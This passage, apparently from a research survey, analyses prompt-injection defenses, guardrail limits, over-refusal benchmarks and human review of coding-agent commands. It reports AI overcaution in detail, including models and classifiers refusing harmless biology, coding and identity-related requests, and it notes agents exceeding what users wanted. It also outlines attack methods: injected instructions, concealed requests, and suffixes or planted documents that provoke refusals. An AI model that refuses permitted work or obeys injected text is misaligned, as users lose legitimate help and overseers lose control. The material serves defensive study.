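An agent can also resist an injection by silently leaving out the suspicious text. This is a partial abstention, and the user may never notice it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that measures how often agents leave text out this way.

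Suppose a model is asked to list all universities in a document, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" into the document. If the model obeys the inserted text, it answers "California". If it treats the text as part of the document, it correctly adds Stanford to its list. If it ignores the text, it lists only the other universities. Ordinary prompt injection tests score the last two outcomes as equally secure.

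Of the 1,168 such items in SecFid, 310 call for a list, 307 for a count, 278 for a translation and 273 for an edited document. *Security* is the share of items on which the model does not obey the inserted text, and *fidelity* is the share on which the model does not ignore that text. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, defenses and reasoning settings. The last column below shows how often the model treated the text as data.

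| Model and defense | Security | Fidelity | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 87.3% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
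| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% |

No combination came close to 100% on both measures. Security alone is also a poor guide. The two defenses for Llama 3.1 8B score almost the same on security, but DefensiveTokens made the model drop the inserted text about twice as often.

The fidelity score has a serious flaw, however. It counts every output that doesn't ignore the text, including hijacked and garbled ones. A model that refused every task would score 100% on both measures. SecAlign lowers the larger Llama model's fidelity by 25 points but raises the share of text it treats as data, shown in the last column, by 13 points. On about three quarters of the items where the defended model dropped text, the undefended model had obeyed the attacker, which is a worse failure.

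Further training can also ease the trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for treating inserted text as data and least for obeying it. On the editing tasks, which were left out of this training, the model then treated inserted text as data in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.2%, and obeyed it in 0.7%, down from 1.1%. The inserted texts were fixed in advance, so the result may not hold against adaptive attacks.

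Their theoretical argument is about costs. Let q be the probability that a piece of text is an attack, C₁ the cost of being hijacked and C₂ the cost of dropping harmless text. Keeping the text has an expected cost of q·C₁, and dropping it costs (1 − q)·C₂, so dropping is better when

q > C₂/(C₁ + C₂).

The threshold is 1% for a payment agent with C₁ = 99 and C₂ = 1, and 80% for a translation service with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 4. At q = 10%, the payment agent should therefore drop the text and the translation service should keep it. This rule penalizes dropping text only if the text was harmless, whereas Chow's rule applies a penalty c to every abstention.

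No rule that ignores how harmful each kind of error is can be best in every setting. This result is limited, because a defense with an adjustable threshold avoids the problem.

### Does every fixed set of rules fail?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the much broader claim that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST quoted him saying this in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* in June 2026. His proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

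A filter with a finite set of rules can block every harmful answer without ever needing an update. Suppose a shop puts a language model behind a filter that accepts only three requests, word for word: "What are your opening hours?", "Where is my order?" and "How do I return an item?" The filter refuses everything else. If the model's answers to these three are safe, no prompt can extract anything harmful, even if the model knows how to make a weapon.

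We can see where the proof goes wrong by considering the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where n is some large number. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, but only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true for all but finitely many of the blocked prompts. But a checker cannot prove it for any of them. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for some prompt, then output that prompt. That program would be much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

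This argument is sound, and it applies to the shop's filter too. The filter can't prove how long a program must be to output a given prompt, but it only has to check whether the prompt is on the list. So the existence of unprovable facts about program length does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts get past every policy.

The version for prompts of limited length has the same gap and another one. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, but the proof still counts the checker's failure to prove it as a success for the theorem.

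No general method can answer some questions about what programs do, so a filter might be unable to classify every request correctly. But a filter that may refuse can accept only the requests it has verified as harmless. If it cannot verify a harmless request, it refuses unnecessarily but does not allow a harmful answer. A repaired theorem would therefore have to require the filter to accept a wide range of useful requests.

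NIST advises organizations to keep searching for new attacks, update their defenses and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is sensible advice for systems that accept free text, even without an argument from Gödel's theorems, because attackers keep finding new ways around their filters.

### Which assumptions the replies deny

A *stronger filter* violates the assumption that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues' theorem on input filters requires the gap in speed to be larger than any fixed multiple. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t raised to some power below 1. If that power were 1/2 and t were a trillion, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's computing power may fall outside the theorem, but it could still fail in practice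 because nobody knows a shortcut for solving the puzzles.

Giving the filter more computing power does not help if the model is built to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove that when the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter with a realistic running time can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This proof doesn't need time-lock puzzles. More computing power also doesn't get around Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, because the facts the filter lacks are not in the text.

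*Access to the model's internals* drops the assumption that the filter works only from the outside. M′ has to decode a concealed request before responding to it, so a monitor inside the system could look for the request at that point. The model could also refuse without a filter's help. M′ responds to a concealed request almost as M would to the plain one, so if M refuses the plain request, M′ nearly always refuses the concealed one. Real models are less consistent. Quanta Magazine describes an attack from October 2025 in which Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok decoded concealed requests and returned forbidden information.

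*Restricted input formats* leave harmless prompts with too little variety to hide anything. Choosing one request from a list of 1,000 conveys only about 10 bits of information, far too little for a time-lock puzzle built from numbers hundreds of digits long. The drawback is that users can make only those 1,000 requests.

A milder restriction keeps free text but marks where it came from. *Meta SecAlign* (2025), the source of one of the defenses in the table above, gives untrusted data its own input role and trains the model not to follow instructions there. The model can then tell that the refund email came from outside, but not whether the department head approved the refund, so the theorem on identical situations still applies. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, the SecAlign model sent unauthorized replies to 88.2% of emails that claimed authorization, compared with 54.0% for the Llama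 model it was based on. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also found that models defended by such training may reject harmless text merely because it comes late in a prompt.

*Limiting what an agent may do* gives a system an alternative to dropping suspicious text or letting it take effect, which Hermon and colleagues assume are the only options. A translator with no access to email can translate a malicious instruction to send a message, but it cannot send the message. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, which check an agent's actions against a fixed policy outside the model. The developers of several of these systems report almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection.

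Such limits don't remove the trade-off that arises when genuine and forged approvals look identical. A policy that forbids all refunds approved by email also blocks the genuine ones. But capping these refunds at $50 lets the assistant handle most small claims and limits the loss from a forged approval to $50.

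## How often do AI systems refuse harmless requests, and what does that cost?

Measured refusal rates for harmless requests range from under 1% for some models on ordinary text to nearly 100% for one filter on biology questions. Even a low rate means many harmless requests are refused, because most services probably receive far more of them than harmful ones.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its filter refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The filter therefore makes 950 correct refusals and 9,990 wrong ones, so under 9% of its refusals are correct. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only to 9.1%, while refusing 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 1% would raise it to about 49%.

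A filter with these figures wrongly refuses about 10.5 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That is worthwhile if the answer would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if it would have been a rude joke.

### Why models refuse safe questions

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a computer program. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas's *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 declined to explain "how to harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

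Refusals of harmless requests are partly a side effect of safety training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless but alarmingly worded prompts.

Training a model to give response y to a prompt x also changes the probability of y for other prompts x′. To a first approximation,

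change in P(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K is large if the same adjustments to the model's parameters affect its output on both prompts. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and merely alarming ones, and that it stayed high throughout training. A model that learns to refuse the harmful prompts therefore becomes more likely to refuse the alarming ones too. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms, rose to about 10% for part of the training.

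### What the benchmarks count as a refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways in which a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game. It also includes 200 unsafe variants to detect models that answer everything. The researchers labeled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes declining and then answering anyway. With its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%.

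*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing and checking of harmless test prompts. A language model wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. A program detected refusals on the full set by searching for typical phrases, while GPT-4 judged the responses to the hard subset. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard prompts, Llama-3-70B 37.7% and GPT-4o 6.7%.

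Some of those refusals may have been correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be harmful, or about 1,440 out of 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so these may be heavily overrepresented in a subset of refused prompts.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used two language models to build *FalseReject*, a dataset of harmless prompts that look harmful. One model wrote the prompts, and the other judged whether they were really unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one model from a test group refused it, and people then checked the test set of about 1,100 prompts. A judge model labels each response as a direct refusal, a safe partial answer or a full answer. The *compliance rate* is roughly the share of full answers, while the *useful safety rate* also gives credit for partial answers. Llama-3.1-405B scored 56% on compliance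 and 75% on useful safety. Of the 29 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest compliance rate, at 88%, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 50%.

The researchers chose prompts that models were likely to refuse, so none of these figures shows how often models refuse ordinary users. The refusal rate also depends heavily on which prompts are used. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.0% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the same model refused 3.67% of prompts on OR-Bench (apparently the full set), 3.78% on XSTest and 0.53% on BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

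### Do models that refuse more also resist more harmful requests?

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They collected over 7.1 million responses to prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest, BOLD and ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about social groups. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response.

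On OR-Bench, the two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). These nine models show the range:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.38% | 1.76% |
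| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

The Indian model Airavata shows that refusing often does not make a model safe. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, do well on both safety and avoiding needless refusals, at least when tested on a fixed set of harmful prompts rather than adaptive attacks.

However, the near-zero correlation depends on including one model, Airavata. Recalculating it from the published figures without Airavata gives r = −0.40, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe responses. With only 20 models, a correlation of this size could still be due to chance (p is about 0.08), but Al Hasan and Biswas overstate the evidence when they call the two failures "effectively orthogonal".

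The harmful compliance rate is also hard to measure, and random measurement error pulls a correlation toward zero. When a second judge model labeled the same responses, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates at only 0.356. One of the researchers then checked 50 cases on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and sided with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those counts can't both be right, because they add up to 88 and the researcher could side with only one judge in each disagreement.

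Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal behavior is stable within a family of models, but the evidence is thin. On ToxiGen, three successive small Llama models had over-refusal rates of 6.62%, 17.08% and 8.61%, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

In 2024, Cui and colleagues had found a strong rank correlation (0.89) across 32 models between refusal rates for harmless and harmful prompts. They used the hard subset and a different group of models. For harmful prompts, they counted only refusals as successes, whereas the audit also gives credit for safe answers, such as one that corrects the premise of a hateful question.

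Neither comparison shows what happens when a developer makes one system stricter. Lowering a filter's cutoff adds refusals without removing any, so it can't reduce wrong refusals. Only a better filter can reduce both wrong refusals and missed harmful requests at once.

Tests on individual systems are consistent with this. Cui and colleagues gave four models a system prompt telling them to be safe as well as helpful, and all four refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals rose by roughly 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. The trade-off was better for Mistral Large, whose refusals rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones.

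### False refusals in deployed systems

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that the model's classifiers caused a switch to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. This figure is per session rather than per request and includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-refusal rate.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes the effect on results from two testing companies. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.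 In a small test on the website seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. If the new classifier makes the right decisions, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary.

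In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. It defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question is therefore over-refusal but not a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block virology.

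Models can also refuse harmless requests themselves, apart from any blocking by classifiers. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 did this very rarely on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, in the same month that the classifiers were blocking nearly all biology requests. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity-related coding tests, but refused more harmless ones too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

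### Who pays for it

Professional biologists have lost the most. Even after the August update, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", because it still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The problem is difficult because useful and dangerous work overlap. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

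Before the update, the classifier also often sent everyday questions about symptoms and lab results to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a stricter cybersecurity classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some users were blocked on their first message, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

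Falling back to a weaker model hurts the user less than a plain refusal, because the user still gets an answer. For a high-school biology question, that answer is probably just as good. But a researcher who needs something only Fable 5 can do still won't get it.

Refusals can also restrict access to information on contested subjects. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics. But GPT-4.1 refused text about Israel substantially more often in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Such changes can happen unannounced, so a single test can soon be out of date.

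Al Hasan and Biswas found that models refuse harmless prompts about some social groups more often than those about others. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a person who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

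They also conclude that models protect racial and religious groups better than disabled people. Airavata's results support this, as it responded unsafely to 8.99% of harmful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any model and group. But DeepSeek-R1-7B's highest rate, 0.59%, was for prompts about Jewish people. In most of the larger models, the rates for different groups differ by less than a percentage point.

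Abstaining when uncertain can be unfair in a way that the overall error rate hides. Suppose a system makes 60 errors on 900 cases from group A and 40 errors on 100 cases from group B. With a confidence threshold, it answers 800 of group A's cases, with 10 errors, and 60 of group B's, with 30 errors. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%, but group B's rises from 40% to 50%, because the system is often confident when it is wrong about that group. The system also answers only 60% of group B's cases, compared with 89% of group A's.

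### Ways to refuse less without answering more harmful requests

Lu and colleagues tried to stop models from refusing harmless prompts because they represent them much like harmful ones. Before ordinary safety training, they showed a model 250 alarming but safe prompts and 500 harmful ones, and adjusted its early and middle layers to make its internal representations of the two kinds less similar. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first share rose from 34% to 71% and the second fell from 95% to 94%. Adding safe prompts from the same source, paired with helpful answers, to the ordinary safety training didn't improve Llama-3-8B's OR-Bench score.

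The method lowers a model's general ability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on a set of hard science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test.

Partial answers are another remedy. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods needs to know what to watch for, but not how to disable a security tag. A model can explain the first and leave out the second without deciding whether the person really owns a shop. OpenAI adopted this approach in 2025 under the name *safe completions*, training models on the safety of their responses instead of on sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. This helps when harmless and harmful requests look alike, but a user who needs the part the model leaves out still doesn't get it.

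Zhang and colleagues trained models to separate the safe and unsafe readings of a request, answer the safe one and explain the concern about the other. Llama-3-8B's useful safety rate rose from 57% to 99% on test prompts from their own dataset, FalseReject, but only from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard prompts. Safety on harmful prompts did not fall.

These scores can be misleading because a safe partial answer counts as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave a safe partial answer to every request would score 100% on both. Some models in the study came close to that after training on examples of such answers.

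A developer can also use information about the user to decide when a model should refuse. Anthropic plans to give vetted biologists access to more of its models' abilities, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk. The opening arithmetic shows why this could work. If 10% of flagged users' requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, then 91% of its refusals are correct. The benefit depends on accurate flags, and a harmless user flagged by mistake gets worse service on every borderline question.

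### How much over-refusal is acceptable?

Anthropic justifies a high rate of blocked harmless requests by arguing that helping someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic, whereas a blocked question is frustrating. A broad filter also let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one. *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that a wide "safety margin" of blocked but probably harmless requests protects against attacks, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only that margin. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that, for users, the realistic alternative to getting the weaker model 5% of the time was getting it all the time. It still calls for Anthropic to lower the rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

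The case against starts from the fact that making a filter stricter can add far more wrong refusals per extra harmful request stopped than the filter's average. Suppose the filter in the opening example is tightened to catch 97% of harmful requests instead of 95%, but wrongly refuses 3% of the others instead of 1%. It stops 20 more harmful requests and makes 19,980 more wrong refusals, or 999 for each. Even if the original filter was worthwhile at 10.5 wrong refusals per harmful request stopped, tightening it may not be worthwhile at 999. A stricter filter may also make it easier for attackers to provoke refusals that deny service to others.

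The benefit can also be small. The stricter cybersecurity classifier was a response to a method that Amazon researchers had used to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. It blocks that method more than 99% of the time. But every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Attackers therefore lost little, while programmers got more false alarms. A high rate of wrong refusals is easier to justify in biology, where Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give an attacker help that isn't available elsewhere.

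## Can attackers provoke refusals, and can people handle the escalated cases?

Attackers can provoke refusals, and in some tests they did so for most of the requests they targeted. People often handle escalated cases badly. In one large experiment, testers who had to approve a coding agent's commands stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands.

A guarantee that a system is "correct or abstains" rules out wrong answers but allows any number of abstentions. An attacker who can't get a bad message past a spam filter may still be able to make the filter hold back everyone's mail. A detector that answers every clean input correctly and abstains on every altered one has zero robust risk under Tramèr's measure R⊥, even though an attacker can make it abstain on every input by altering them all.

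### Charging for provoked abstentions

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found that a defense called CCAT comes close to this extreme. It rejected under 2% of clean handwritten digits, and its robust accuracy by Tramèr's measure was 75.5% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 40% of its range. But an attacker could get 99.3% of the digits rejected while changing no pixel by more than 2% of its range.

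Chen and colleagues therefore charge for rejecting altered inputs, and they charge more for small alterations, because a good classifier should be able to handle those. If an attacker has moved an input by a distance r, rejecting it costs ℓ(r), which starts at 1 and never rises as r grows. Their *step loss* is 1 up to a chosen fraction of the attacker's limit ε, and 0 beyond it. Their *ramp loss* falls gradually:

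ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ.

With t = 2, the loss is 0.81 for rejecting an input moved by a tenth of ε and 0.25 for rejecting one moved by half of ε. A wrong answer always has a loss of 1. The *total robust loss* is the highest loss an attacker can cause within ε of a clean input, averaged over all clean inputs.

If the step loss applies only to clean inputs, the total is R⊥. If it applies to every input within ε of a clean one, each provoked abstention counts as much as a wrong answer. Abstaining then no longer helps, because replacing each ⊥ with a guess could only lower the loss. Every limit on classifiers that must answer therefore applies in full.

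Between these extremes, abstention can help. Suppose a classifier labels all clean inputs correctly, and each lies more than 3ε/4 from the boundary between labels. An attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can still push some of them across. If the system abstains within ε/4 of the boundary, as in Laidlaw and Feizi's construction, the attacker can no longer cause a wrong answer, because that would mean crossing the boundary and going another ε/4 beyond it, which is more than ε. The attacker can still provoke abstentions, but only with moves larger than ε/2, since the system answers correctly after any smaller move.

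Chen and colleagues approximate this construction. They train a network to resist attacks, then run a short search near each new input for a point that the network labels differently, and reject the input if they find one. On CIFAR-10, they set the search distance so that the system rejected about 5% of the clean images it would have classified correctly.

Against adaptive attacks of the size used in training, this cut the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 12.8% in relative terms compared with the best earlier method. Against attacks twice as large, the relative reduction was at least 7.3%. The loss there fell from 0.849 to at most 0.787, so the attacker still succeeded most of the time.

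A penalty for refusing that shrinks the further an input has been altered makes sense when heavily altered inputs are hard to classify anyway. It makes less sense against an attacker who wants to deny service, because they can alter the input by the full distance ε, where the ramp loss is zero, and the user still gets no answer.

### False refusals in language-model safeguards

A provoked refusal does the most damage when the attacker's material ends up in other people's requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied an attacker who has a copy of the guard model and can add a short text to users' requests. The attack made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests.

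Images can also provoke refusals. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made invisible changes to ordinary pictures that caused guard models to reject requests containing them. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time across four guard models, again with access to the models' weights. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch the guard off, which could let harmful answers through.

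Shi and colleagues' guards wrongly blocked at most 0.4% of requests with unaltered images. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that the test's design made this rate low, because it used only images that the guard had already rated safe. The low rate makes the attack look even more dramatic, but it doesn't show that guards rarely block harmless requests in ordinary use.

Attackers can sometimes provoke refusals without access to the target model. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. They planted documents that made nine language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refuse harmless questions. They had prepared these documents on other models, and they attribute the success to developers training their models to refuse for similar reasons. A service that sends refused requests to a second model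 may therefore get a second refusal.

PQ learning protects honest users from an attacker who fills a batch with bad inputs, but it doesn't help when the attacker's material is inside the honest user's own request.

Making a detector stricter can also make refusals easier to provoke. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that pop-up attacks compromised two web agents in 91.5% and 87.0% of runs, despite a detector. Retraining the detector on such pages stopped every attack, but raised its false alarm rate on legitimate pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. An attacker could then often interrupt the second agent with a harmless pop-up.

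### Applicants who adapt to the rules

Many people who manipulate a system want it to accept them, like a job seeker who exaggerates on a résumé. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models this as a game. A decision-maker announces a classifier and a rule for abstaining. Applicants then decide whether to spend resources to look better than they are, and they benefit only if the system accepts them.

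For any fixed classifier, the best abstention rule never leaves the decision-maker worse off than having no abstention, because "never abstain" is one of the available rules. This result depends on choosing the best rule, which requires knowing how applicants will respond, and a badly chosen rule can do harm.

In their main example, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and applicants with scores above 0 are qualified. Suppose that acceptance isn't worth the effort of raising one's apparent score by more than 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 pretends to have a score of 0 and gets in, so the system wrongly accepts a quarter of all applicants. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.2, the best rule is to abstain on apparent scores between −1 and 1. Unqualified applicants would then have to raise their apparent scores by more than 1 to get in, so they don't try. The average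 loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

However, qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate too, even though the old rule accepted them as they were. The decision-maker's loss doesn't include this burden on them.

Abstention discourages manipulation in this example only if manipulation is difficult enough. If applicants can raise their scores by as much as 3, the best rule increases the average amount of manipulation by unqualified applicants from 0.5 to 0.625, because those who manipulate raise their scores by more, even though fewer do so. The model also assumes that applicants can change only how they appear, not how qualified they are, and that nobody wants to cause an abstention.

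### When to hand a case to a person

When a person takes over, the penalty c in Chow's rule depends on how likely the person is to get the case right and how much of their time it takes. *Learning to defer* means training a system to make this comparison for each case. If an error costs 1 and the person's time costs b, the system should hand over a case x when

P(person is wrong on x) + b < P(system is wrong on x).

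Suppose the system has a 20% chance of being wrong, the person has a 5% chance, and b is 0.1. The average loss is 0.15 if the system hands the case over and 0.20 if it keeps it, so the person should take the case. If the person is tired and has a 15% chance of being wrong, the average loss from handing over rises to 0.25, so the system should keep the case.

Attackers can also target the part of the system that assigns cases. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images in 100 categories, with a small network and three simulated experts. Slightly altering the images reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2% by sending them to the wrong place, without affecting the experts' judgment. An attacker could use the same approach to overload one expert or to send paid work to an accomplice. A more robust training method kept accuracy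 at 49.8% under attack, but lowered it to 67.0% on unaltered images.

Even without an attack, the review workload can be very large. The filter in the earlier over-refusal example flags 10,940 of every million requests. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 912 hours. If the million requests arrive in a single day, that requires about 130 people reviewing for seven hours each. Of the flagged requests, 950 are harmful, so each reviewer would see about one per hour.

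An attacker who provokes another 10,000 escalations adds 833 hours of work, probably at little expense. The service then has to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each case or keep users waiting. Each of these raises the cost of handing over a case, either by increasing b or by causing more human errors. Provoked escalations can therefore hurt users whose requests the attacker never touched.

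### How well do people review?

Recent evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. That alone doesn't prove users are careless, since most commands are probably safe.

A controlled experiment described in the same post is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

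Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. Still, the gap is very large. Fatigue explains only part of it, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

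Smaller studies suggest that many people approve prompts out of habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, and some skipped reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts the agent.

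Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that runs a script without showing what the script contains.

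Running the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reports an 84% reduction, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), though this works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Asking users about larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

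Under the learning-to-defer rule, the classifier should have handled the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment instead of a person. But the classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and a slower check that reviews those flagged by the first. Together they wrongly block only 0.4% of harmless actions, but they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

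### Agents that stop halfway

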